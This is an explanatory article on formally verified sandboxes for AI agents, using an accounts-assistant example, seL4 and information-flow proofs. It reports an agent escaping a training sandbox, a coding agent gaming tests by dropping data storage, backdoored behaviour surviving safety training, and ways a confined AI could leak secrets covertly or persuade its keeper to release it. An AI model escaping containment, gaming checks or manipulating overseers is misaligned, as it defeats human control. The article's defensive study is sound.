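# What a verified sandbox guarantees when the AI agent inside can persuade people

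## What is a verified sandbox for an AI agent?

A verified sandbox is an environment that holds an AI agent to limits backed by mathematical proof. Engineers write the limits as exact rules, and a computer checks a proof that the sandbox enforces them in every case its mathematical model covers. An agent is an AI model that acts through software in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, lists tools that agents commonly have: web browsing, running code, files and databases, messages to other agents, and outside services such as mail and payments.

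The sandbox is the software and hardware that limit what the agent can read, change and contact. Most sandboxes come with no proof that these limits hold. Programs such as Docker isolate the agent's process from the rest of the machine. Engineers trust these programs because they have audited them and fixed the faults they found, but the isolation sometimes fails. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

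Proof is an attempt to do better than auditing, and it has recently been applied to working software. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved limits for PocketFlow, a small agent framework, the layer of software that turns a model's output into actions. In their version, an agent can read files only inside one workspace folder, call only the tools on a fixed list, and take only a fixed number of steps. They believe it is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework. They call the proved layer a "containment layer" and use "sandbox" only for the isolation beneath it. In the wider sense, "sandbox" covers both, since they form a single enclosure from the agent's side.

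Security specialists rate the goal fairly highly. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. Permission frameworks for agents came third, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. One co-author runs a company that sells agent oversight tools and, as the paper discloses, could gain from both recommendations.

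### The accounts assistant and its rules

An AI agent might work as an accounts assistant in a small firm. It reads invoices in one folder, pays suppliers on an approved list up to £1,000 a payment, and sends text to a clerk. It has no other network access. The clerk has more power than the assistant because she can add suppliers to the list and approve payments above £1,000.

The sandbox lets the assistant request three kinds of action, and this fixed list is its action space:

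- read(f), where f is a file;
- pay(s, a), where s is a supplier and a is an amount in pounds;
- send(r, t), where r is a recipient and t is a text.

The letters in brackets are the action's arguments, which the assistant fills in. If the AI model produces anything else, such as a request to open a web page, the sandbox has no matching action. As Moon and Varshney write, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it."

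A specification is one or more precisely stated rules that a proof shows to hold. The assistant's specification has three rules. Each can also be written as a predicate, a statement that is true or false once its variables have values.

| Rule | In plain words | As a predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The assistant reads only files in the invoice folder. | read(f) ⇒ f ∈ Invoices |
| Paying | It pays only suppliers on the approved list, and at most £1,000 a payment. | pay(s, a) ⇒ s ∈ Approved and 0 < a ≤ 1000 |
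| Contact | Apart from making payments, it contacts only the clerk. | send(r, t) ⇒ r = clerk |

The arrow means that whenever the sandbox carries out the action on the left, the condition on the right holds. The sign ∈ means "is a member of". A payment of £400 to a listed supplier satisfies the paying rule, but a payment of £1,001 to the same supplier breaks it, so the sandbox must refuse that request. The contact rule prevents other network access because pay and send are the only actions that reach outside the machine.

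A program can apply these rules using only the action, its arguments and the system's own records, such as the current list of approved suppliers. It doesn't have to interpret any text. These rules are boundary properties, the kind that Moon and Varshney's method can prove. The text t appears only on the left of the contact rule, so the assistant may write anything to the clerk.

The rules bind only the assistant. When the clerk adds a supplier to the Approved list, the paying rule then applies to the longer list. When she approves a payment of £5,000, the payment is made on her authority, and the assistant's limit remains £1,000.

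### How proof differs from testing

People ordinarily check whether the sandbox enforces its rules by testing it. A tester requests payments of £999, £1,000 and £1,001, a payment to a supplier who is off the list, and a file in another folder, then checks which ones the sandbox allows. But there are too many possible cases to test them all. If the firm has 50 approved suppliers and pays in whole pence, the assistant can make five million different permitted payments, and 25 trillion different pairs of payments in a row. The number of forbidden requests is unlimited, and a fault might appear only for one odd amount or after a particular sequence of earlier actions.

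Formal verification replaces testing individual cases with a proof that covers all of them. Whoever writes the proof starts with a request to pay an unspecified amount a to an unspecified supplier s, and follows it through the code. If the sandbox's check finds that s is on the list and a is within the limit, the payment goes out and the payment rule holds. If the check fails, no payment goes out, so the rule still holds. This argument doesn't depend on the particular supplier or amount, so it covers every one. To cover sequences of actions, the proof must also show that the system starts in a state that satisfies the rules, and that every possible action from such a state leads to another state that satisfies them. The rules then hold after any number of actions.

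*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from data compression. Compression software must restore exactly the file it was given, and a project called lean-zip has a proof that its program does so for any data and any setting. Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement that it store data, which left the database useless but still able to pass every test. This story is usually told as a warning about tests, but it also applies to proofs, because a proof would have exposed the fault only if someone had written into the specification that a database must store data.

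Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was the labour it required. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the project behind Dafny, the programming language Moon and Varshney used for their proof, gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code). CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. AI has since reduced that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

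Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why it need not matter whether a person or an AI wrote a proof meant to protect people from an AI. A separate program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid step, and it is small enough for people to verify. A model that produces nonsense has to try again. However, the checker cannot tell whether the specification was the right one, and in Moon and Varshney's project AI models wrote much of the specification as well as the proof.

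The word "verified" also means different things in different systems, depending on what has been proved. Moon and Varshney proved that the part of the framework that carries out actions follows its rules. *Tether* (2026) presents a system that runs each proposed action in a temporary, isolated copy of the environment and allows it only if its observed effects comply with a policy. Its designers can prove facts about the policy, such as that it never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file, but the results for the whole system come from tests, in which it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped fewer than 5% of harmless actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires the agent to attach to each request a proof that the request is safe. If the agent cannot find one, the request does not run, and the task may fail. Watson (2026), in *What we have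 learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes work at the chip company NVIDIA on the narrower question of how to reason formally about changes to a long-running agent's permissions.

All these proofs concern software. More ambitious proposals, known as guaranteed safe AI, would extend proof to a mathematical model of the world outside the computer.

### Why leave the agent's goals out of it?

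The accounts assistant might try to pay the wrong person for several reasons. It might misread an invoice, or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in one. Training might also have left the AI model with aims that its makers never intended. Making the model itself safe requires dealing with each of these causes separately and knowing a good deal about what goes on inside the model. The proof of the paying rule holds whatever the cause, because it covers every request that the assistant could make.

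Moon and Varshney compare this with older engineering. The control rods of a nuclear reactor drop by gravity when active control fails, and a pressure relief valve opens at its threshold whatever caused the pressure. Neither depends on the rest of the plant working properly. Safety methods that act on the AI model, by contrast, depend on how the model behaves, and Moon and Varshney cite research where this caused problems. Models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour kept it through standard safety training, and the reasoning models write out does not always match what produced their answers.

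They rank safety methods by how many situations each one covers. Trying to provoke bad behaviour, or monitoring for it, covers the situations somebody has tried. Training a model to behave well covers, at best, the kinds of input the training assumed. They say only a proof about the sandbox covers every action the agent can request, and they give a theorem that states the conditions for this.

Verified sandboxes appeal to anyone worried about AI systems cleverer than the people in charge of them. Other safeguards may weaken as the agent becomes more capable, since a better agent may be better at getting round them. A proof that covers every possible request does not weaken in this way, because a more intelligent agent is still limited to the same three kinds of action, and an accounts assistant faces the same £1,000 limit however capable it is.

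This advantage depends on keeping the list short and specific. If the firm gave its assistant a general command line, which can run any program, that one permitted action would allow almost anything a computer can do. Moon and Varshney accept that their guarantee would then be worth very little. They also accept that it doesn't cover truthfulness, deception or persuasion, and they recommend using it alongside other methods.

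### From confined programs to boxed AI

The underlying problem dates back to at least 1973, when Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how someone (the "customer") could run another person's program (the "service") on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. He wanted a method that would work for any program. A misbehaving program might get stuck, but it would be unable to leak the data.

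Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as a file that the service's owner can open later or a message to another of the owner's programs. Less obviously, a service can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program can read the resulting changes in speed as a signal. Lampson called this a covert channel, since nobody meant it to carry information. A service can also hide information in its bill, which is a legitimate channel because the bill has to exist and the owner has to see it. He estimated that restricting the bill's form could cut the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but eliminating it would take "more far-reaching measures".

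Forbidding the service to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce the customer's choice. He did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

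Twenty years later, writers on the future of AI were discussing a similar arrangement with a superhuman machine in the place of the service. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reports a proposal by Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, to hold such machines within rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a thin line of communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set it free. (People later acted out versions of this scene, with one playing the AI and another its keeper.)

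Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, reused Lampson's word "confinement" to define an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for it. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", a phrase that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) addresses a more practical need, because research teams will have to test a powerful system before they use it. Researchers have never settled on one term, and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treats AI boxing, AI containment and AI confinement as synonyms.

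Lampson and Vinge were worried about different people, though. Lampson's leak goes to the service's owner, an accomplice who wants the data and knows where to look for it. Vinge was worried about the keeper, who doesn't want to let the machine out but does so because its advice seemed good. In the accounts office, the clerk is in the keeper's position.

Even with a sound proof of the assistant's three rules, harm can still occur in three ways. First, the assistant may persuade the clerk to do what it cannot do itself, such as adding a supplier or approving a larger payment. Second, actions that each obey the rules may combine to cause a harm that none would cause alone. Third, the rules or the mathematical model may be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) stresses that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification.

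## What can be proved about an agent nobody can predict?

A proof about ordinary software starts from the program's code, which determines what the program does with each input. An AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can work out from those numbers what the model will request next. In their May 2026 paper, Moon and Varshney avoid this problem by assuming only one thing about the model, that each of its requests reaches the sandbox as one of the listed kinds of action.

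### An AI that may return anything

Dafny lets a programmer declare a procedure and leave its body empty. The declaration fixes only the type of value the procedure returns, so Dafny has to check the rest of the program against every value of that type. Specialists call this "havoc". Moon and Varshney represent the AI model as an empty procedure whose return type is the action space. For the accounts assistant, the proof therefore has to hold for requests to read any file, pay any amount to anybody, or send any text to any recipient, in any order and even if the requests never stop.

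The proof holds even if the model answers the same prompt differently each time, because each run still produces one definite sequence of requests and the proof covers all sequences. For the proof to hold, the code that converts the model's text into an action only has to produce an action of a listed kind. If it garbled a request for £100 into one for £1 million, the result would still be a payment request, and the sandbox would check it like any other.

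### A rule for every step

Moon and Varshney describe the sandbox as a labelled transition system, a standard way of writing down how a machine moves from one state to the next. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states. For the assistant, a state holds the Approved list and a log of the payments made so far.
- A is the action space.
- E is the set of boundary events, which are the effects that reach the outside, such as a payment sent or a text delivered. A refused request produces a "no effect" event.
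- s⁰ is the starting state.
- → is the transition relation. For each state and action, it gives the events and next states that may follow.

Since s now stands for a state and a for an action, let pay(x, n) be a request to pay n pounds to supplier x, and let paid(x, n) be the event in which the money leaves. The safety policy is a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′), which is true or false of a single step. Its four arguments are the state before the step, the action, the event and the state after. For the paying rule, Π is true when:

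e = paid(x, n) ⇒ x ∈ Approved(s) and 0 < n ≤ 1000

The condition applies to the event, so the assistant may request a payment of £50,000 to a stranger any number of times. Every such step satisfies Π as long as the sandbox returns "no effect". A sandbox that refused every request would also satisfy Π, so a proof of this kind is no evidence that the assistant can do its job.

The claim to prove is that no sequence of requests, however long or clever, can result in a payment to an unlisted supplier. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is that every supplier in the payment log is on the Approved list.

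At the start the log is empty, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds in some state s, and the AI returns an arbitrary action.

1. If the action is a read or a send, neither the log nor the list changes.
2. If it is pay(x, n) and the sandbox's check succeeds, then x is on the list. The log gains x, and everyone in it is still on the list.
3. If it is pay(x, n) and the check fails, no money leaves and the log stays as it was.
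4. The clerk may also add a supplier between two requests. The list grows, so everyone in the log is still on it.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests.

The fourth case would fail if the clerk could also remove suppliers. A supplier paid in March and removed in April would be in the log but not on the list, even though nobody had made a wrong payment, so Dafny would reject the proof. The engineer would have to change the log to record, with each payment, whether the supplier was on the list at the time. Much of the work in proofs like this is finding a statement that stays true after every step.

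### From the description to the program

So far the proof concerns a description of the sandbox that is simple enough to reason about. The program that runs has more detail, and might store amounts in pence and suppliers as bank account numbers. A second proof links the two by showing that everything the program can do matches something the description allows, which computer scientists call refinement.

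Write M for the abstract model and I for the implementation. They share the same action space. Moon and Varshney use two relations to connect them. The relation R pairs each state of M with the states of I that represent it, so a set of supplier names goes with a table of those suppliers' accounts. The relation Q does the same for events. It pairs "£400 paid to Smith Ltd" with an instruction to the bank to move 40,000 pence to Smith Ltd's account. I refines M if three conditions hold:

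- **R1, initial states.** R pairs the two starting states.
- **R2, step simulation.** Take any two paired states, and any step that I can make on an action a. M can then make a step on the same action, with a paired event, that ends in a paired state.
- **R3, safety preservation.** Whenever M's step satisfies M's policy, the matching step of I satisfies I's policy. In symbols, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s′_M) ⇒ Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s′_I).

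Suppose a programmer types an extra zero, setting the limit at 1,000,000 pence (£10,000). When the assistant requests £5,000 for a listed supplier, the program sends the money. The model M allows only a refusal at that point, and Q doesn't pair a refusal with a transfer, so condition R2 fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

By the soundness theorem, if M satisfies its policy at every step of every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then every step of I satisfies I's policy, no matter which AI chooses the actions.

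The proof of the theorem is another induction, over the steps of any run of the program with any AI. By R1, the run's starting state is paired with a starting state of the model. By R2, each time the program takes a step, the model can take a matching step on the same action, and the two end up in paired states again. The model therefore has a run with the same actions in the same order. By the first premise, every step of the model's run satisfies the model's policy, so by R3, every step of the program's run satisfies the program's policy.

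The theorem concerns events that the model represents. It applies to a real office only if every effect the agent can have on the outside passes through this interface, an assumption called effect exclusivity.

### What changes when the model gets cleverer

In the theorem, an AI is any function that takes the history so far and returns an action, so the result already covers more capable agents. Moon and Varshney conclude that such an agent could defeat the sandbox only by exploiting a difference between the formal description and the running software, or a gap in the policy. They regard both as engineering problems whose difficulty depends on the software and does not change as AI improves.

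They are right about the theorem, but less clearly right about the office. A more capable agent doesn't weaken the proof or add faults to the unproved software, but it is more likely to find any faults that exist, so it matters more whether the proof's assumptions are true. Claude's discoveries of faults in open-source libraries show that AI models are good at finding them.

### The PocketFlow proof

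PocketFlow is a tiny framework, which its developer advertises as 100 lines long. Each workflow is a graph of nodes, and a loop follows the edge that matches the action the current node returns. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action. They proved three invariants, one each for the limits on files, tools and steps.

The invariant for steps is that the step count never exceeds its maximum. The loop adds one to the count at each step, so it must first check that the count is below the maximum. If it checked only that the count was at most the maximum, the count could rise to one above it.

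The AI models that wrote the proof followed a seven-stage process, which Moon and Varshney ran four times on two workflows. One workflow reads files, and the other looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden requests, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

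This demonstration is small, and the paper says the real engineering test is frameworks with dozens of kinds of action, since each kind adds cases to the proof. Even at this size, one rule in one workflow held only because the list it applied to was always empty, and the automatic checks missed the problem.

### Permission tokens in the seL4 kernel

PocketFlow runs on an ordinary, unverified operating system. The best-known exception is seL4, a kernel with a machine-checked proof. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 is unusually small, at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

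In seL4, every permission is a capability, a software token that names an object, such as a block of memory or a channel to another program, and carries the right to use it. (The word has nothing to do with how capable an AI model is.) *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) explains that programs can't forge these tokens because the kernel keeps them in memory that no program can reach, and a program can refer to one only by its position in the program's own collection. If that position is empty, the kernel refuses the request.

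Mainstream systems decide whether to allow an action by checking who is requesting it. An attacker can then trick a program with wide permissions into using them for someone who lacks them. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy. Heiser argues that seL4 avoids this problem because a program can't rely on general permissions and must present a specific token for each action.

The kernel's integrity theorem limits what a program can change. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, represents the policy as a graph. The nodes are the system's components, and the edges carry rights such as Read, Write and Send. When a component calls the kernel and the system changes state, the transition respects integrity if every object belongs to the calling component, is unchanged, or has changed in a way that an edge permits. One permitted change is the delivery of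 a message to a component that was waiting for one.

If the move from s₀ to s₁ respects integrity, and so does the move from s₁ to s₂, then the whole move from s₀ to s₂ does too. By induction, a limit that integrity places on each call also holds over any number of calls.

A program might use the rights it has to collect new ones. Sewell and colleagues rule this out with a second theorem, authority confinement, under which no kernel call can extend the component's rights beyond the graph. The theorem holds only if the graph is drawn sensibly. For instance, if two components are meant to be separate, neither may have the right to pass capabilities to the other. The two theorems took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines of proof. They rest on an earlier proof that the kernel's C code implements its specification. Heiser reports that the earlier proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines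 for 8,500 lines of code.

On seL4, the accounts assistant could run as a component with three capabilities, one each for a program that serves the invoice folder, a payment program, and the clerk's inbox. Whatever code the assistant ran, it could not alter the payment program's memory or reach the bank any other way. But the kernel does not represent suppliers or sums of money, so the payment program would have to enforce the £1,000 limit, and someone would still have to prove that it does. Alhindi, who has run teams of AI agents on seL4, notes that a capability determines which functions an agent may call, "not whether a particular call is right".

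A programming language can also enforce capabilities. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent acts by writing short programs in Scala. Before a program runs, the compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use and rejects the program if it exceeds its allowance. Secret data arrives in a container that accepts only code with no capabilities. The agent can have a secret contract summarised inside the container, for example, but code that tried to send the text anywhere would not compile. People using this system must trust the compiler and the library of tools, whereas seL4's users trust a formally verified kernel.

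### Why secrecy takes two runs

Suppose the firm lets the assistant see its bank balance, which suppliers must not learn. The assistant adopts the habit of paying invoices immediately if the balance is above £10,000 and waiting otherwise.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Secret input | Balance of £12,000 | Balance of £8,000 |
| Other inputs | Smith Ltd's invoice for £400 | Smith Ltd's invoice for £400 |
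| What Smith Ltd sees | £400 today | Nothing today |

Both runs obey the paying rule at every step. Nothing in the first run is suspicious by itself, since the firm wants payments like £400 to a listed supplier. The secret leaks because the runs' inputs differ only in the secret, and Smith Ltd can see a difference between the runs. The policy Π cannot ban this, because it applies to one step of one run at a time.

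Noninterference is the property that changing the inputs in one class cannot change the outputs in another. Let h be a program's secret input, l its public input, and P(h, l) the output that outsiders see. The program has noninterference if:

for all h₁, h₂ and l: P(h₁, l) = P(h₂, l)

The assistant's habit fails the test, with h₁ = £12,000 and h₂ = £8,000.

The confidentiality theorem for seL4 has this two-run form. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues divide the system into partitions, each with its own programs and memory. They assume that all the programs are malicious, work together and know the entire system's code. If two states look the same to the scheduler, which chooses the partition to run, and agree on everything from which partition p may learn during the next n steps, then p has the same contents after n steps from either state, whatever else differed between them.

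A statement about pairs of runs can be true of a model but false of a program that follows the model. For example, a model might allow the reply 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, which reveals nothing, but a program could follow that model and always reply with the secret. Murray and colleagues prevent this by requiring every possible outcome of the first run to match every possible outcome of the second, so the program has no choice left that could reveal the secret. This let them prove the theorem for the kernel's specification and transfer it to the 8,830 lines of C. In 2026 the company Proofcraft extended the confidentiality proof to 64-bit Arm processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and don't cover leaks through timing.

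### Noninterference with a language model in the loop

An AI agent adds two difficulties. A secret can pass through a conversation with the model, where no program can trace it, and the model's replies are partly random. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) deals with both in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents.

Every value in LLMbda is labeled as secret, untrusted, both or neither. Anything computed from a secret value becomes secret too. The conversation with the AI model has its own label, and the model's reply inherits it, because the reply may depend on anything earlier in the conversation.

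Labels alone do not stop a secret from leaking, as one example shows. A program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. Suppose the interpreter simply marks the conversation as secret whenever a secret affects it. If the secret is true, the program sends the second message, the conversation becomes secret, and outsiders never see the answer. If the secret is false, the program skips that message, the conversation stays public, and outsiders see "false", from which they can infer that the secret is false.

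LLMbda prevents this by halting the program when it tries to add the second message. An observer may still learn one bit by noticing the halt, which the theorem allows, but a halted program can't leak a second bit. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks labels, lacked this protection. CaMeL restarts a blocked program in an untracked loop, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

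The model's replies are random, so the theorem has to compare probabilities. For example, a program might answer "yes" or "no", but sometimes halt without an answer.

| | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Secret B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Secret C | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Two rows are compatible if taking the larger probability for each answer gives a total of at most 100%. For A and B, the larger figures are 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%, so the rows are compatible. An observer could attribute the whole difference between them to runs that never finished. For A and C, the larger figures add up to 110%, so the rows are incompatible, and a program that behaved this way would be leaking.

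In symbols, with C for a conversation and e for a program, the theorem is:

if C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

∼ₘ means "looks the same to observer m", the double brackets stand for the probabilities of the results as m sees them, and ⌣ means "is compatible with". If a program always finishes, compatible probabilities are equal. Otherwise they differ by at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 10% for A and B.

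The proof constructs the set of probabilities that covers both rows. Garby and colleagues define a second way of running any program, which replaces each computation with a dummy value as soon as it becomes secret. This version never reads the secret, so it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. It also finishes at least as often as the original, so its probabilities are at least as large as those in either row. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument for every program in the language, including programs that run code the AI model has just written.

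The same theorem applies to trust. Text from an outsider cannot affect anything that LLMbda still labels as trusted, so hidden instructions in an invoice cannot steer a payment tool that accepts only trusted inputs. But that tool would also reject the amount and the supplier's name, since both come from the invoice. LLMbda therefore has an "endorse" command, which lets a program declare an untrusted value trusted. The risk is small if the value comes from a short list. An outsider who can influence the choice among 50 approved suppliers controls about 5.6 bits (log₂ 50) and cannot add a supplier to the list. A further theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data never causes a secret to leak.

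Garby and colleagues also tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Across three AI models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem doesn't exclude such failures, because this agent could endorse untrusted data in the programs it wrote. When it used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and faced no attack, it completed 36 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks, while CaMeL with its security checks on completed 18 of 48. The samples are small, but the gap suggests that a proof of this kind doesn't have to make an agent useless.

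### Which harms does each proof exclude?

All these proofs cover unlimited numbers of cases, but the cases differ, and so do the harms.

| Proof | What it covers | A harm it excludes | A harm it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | Every sequence of requests | Payment to an unlisted supplier | A secret signalled through permitted payments |
| seL4 integrity | Every program the agent could run | Tampering with the payment program | A wrong payment that the payment program accepts |
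| seL4 confidentiality | Every pair of runs that differ only in what the agent may not learn | The agent learning about a payroll file in another partition | The agent passing on what it may read |
| LLMbda noninterference | Every program in the language, with any AI model, on any two inputs that look alike to the observer | The bank balance affecting what suppliers see | A bad payment that the model chooses unprompted |

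Suppose the assistant pays Smith Ltd £400.12 for a £400 invoice, and the extra 12 pence encode a balance of £12,000. Lampson's service could hide data in its bill in much the same way. The assistant's payment satisfies Moon and Varshney's kind of policy, since the supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit. Noninterference rules it out, because a different balance would have produced a different payment.

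Suppose the model tries to pay a stranger because of its training, with no outside influence and no secret involved. In LLMbda, a model's reply counts as trusted if the conversation contains only trusted messages, so the labels alone would allow the payment. The paying rule stops it. A firm that wants protection both from outsiders who steer the model and from the model itself needs both kinds of rule.

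A proof can also cover every program and still establish only a weak property. McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, proves that no program running on his company's agent platform causes an outside effect before a check. But after one check, the property allows any number of further effects without another. In practice, the platform does more than the property requires, because it checks each action separately.

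The contact rule fixes who receives the assistant's messages, seL4 can confine them to one channel, and LLMbda can prevent secrets and outsiders' text from influencing them. A message that used only trusted information could still persuade the clerk to add a supplier without breaking any of these rules.

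## What must the machine underneath do for the proof to hold?

The proof of the paying rule is about a program and a mathematical description of what that program does. The office runs the program on a real computer, and the rule holds only if the computer behaves as the description assumes. The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed but hasn't been proved to.

Moon and Varshney trust the Dafny verifier and compiler to work correctly, along with the code that turns the AI model's text into listed actions. Their theorem doesn't cover the operating system or the hardware, and they recommend ordinary sandboxing to protect against faults there. A fault in any of these layers could undo the guarantee for the accounts assistant.

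| Layer | What it has to do | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Reject every invalid proof | The firm relies on a £1,000 limit that the code doesn't enforce |
| Compiler and runtime | Make the running program behave like the proved source code | The source code refuses a £5,000 payment, but the running program sends it |
| Request converter | Turn the model's text into a read, pay or send request and nothing else | Part of the model's text runs as a program |
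| Operating system | Keep programs away from each other's files, memory and connections | Another program adds a stranger to the Approved list |
| Hardware | Carry out instructions and protect memory as the model assumes | A faulty device overwrites the £1,000 limit in memory |
| Boot code | Load the right software in the right starting state | The assistant starts with its own connection to the bank |

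### Proof checkers make mistakes too

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, is false. The proof was wrong, but the proof assistant Lean accepted it because of a programming mistake in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step (unrelated to an operating system's kernel).

A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated mistake of its own (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Nanoda's developers had already fixed that mistake, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

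In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that second checkers are worth the trouble, since he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the first missed. The mistakes that nanoda caught are evidence against him, although they turned up in a deliberate search rather than in a false proof that someone had relied on. Paulson also points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4.

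Lean's developers responded by verifying the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. If the set theory used in that proof is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a contradiction. A fault in the compiler or runtime could still cause con-leche to accept a false proof, so Lean also ships a translation of it into another programming language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would get past both versions only if both languages' tools had faults.

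This makes the checker one of the safer layers, at least for proofs in Lean. A bug in a checker does harm only if a proof exploits it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reports not having seen an AI agent try this without being told to. But the assistant's proof is in Dafny, which relies on a large automatic solver and does not benefit from Lean's new checkers.

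### Compilers, runtimes and the request converter

Compilers and runtimes have had more ordinary faults. (A runtime is the code that supports a program while it runs, for example by managing memory.) *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports a test in which Claude helped to run a verified program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the code generated from the proved source, but it found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. The original post on kirancodes.me traces one of them to Lean's runtime, where it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

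*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes another fault in Lean outside its kernel, which turned up during an experiment with GPT-5.6. The fault made Lean display a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem.

The accounts assistant's sandbox would depend on a Python interpreter and on Dafny's translation into Python, which Moon and Varshney tested but did not prove correct.

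The proof requires less of the request converter, because the sandbox checks every payment it produces. The converter endangers the paying rule only if it produces something other than a valid action. Python does not enforce declared types, so the converter could pass the sandbox's check a malformed amount, which the proof does not cover.

### What seL4's developers ask users to trust

Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let programs gain powers they should not have had. Running the assistant on seL4 would replace Linux with a kernel that has a proof, and that proof has assumptions of its own. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets them out:

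- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, in the version for Arm processors, are correct. They handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel properly and put it into a correct starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved. A network card with this power could overwrite the kernel.
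- The prover, Isabelle, checked this particular proof correctly.

For some processors, users no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies the compiled kernel against the C code. seL4's developers argue that a short list of things to trust is an advantage, since reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces of code instead of many thousands of lines. They are right about the kernel, but an office also needs a network connection and a payment program, and each makes the list longer.

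Alhindi's prototype runs a team of five accounts agents on seL4 as 22 separate components, eleven of which are device drivers and network software. The design trusts the drivers, the tools, the program that generates the system's layout, and a relay on an ordinary computer that carries messages to the AI model. The prototype also uses a debugging version of the kernel on an emulated processor, which seL4's proofs do not cover. In tests, the kernel refused all 2,095 calls that a deceived model made to functions it had no right to use. This is good evidence that the limits work, but it comes from testing, as it would for any unverified system.

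The proof depends on the processor that runs the software. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws that let one program read another's data. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting them early, and the discarded guesses left traces that a program could detect. Coopersmith (2026) noted on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no protection against these flaws, because processors did not behave as modeled.

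### Why "run any command" empties the guarantee

Even if every layer works, the guarantee depends on effect exclusivity, the assumption that the agent has no effects outside the verified interface. A single badly chosen action can make that assumption false.

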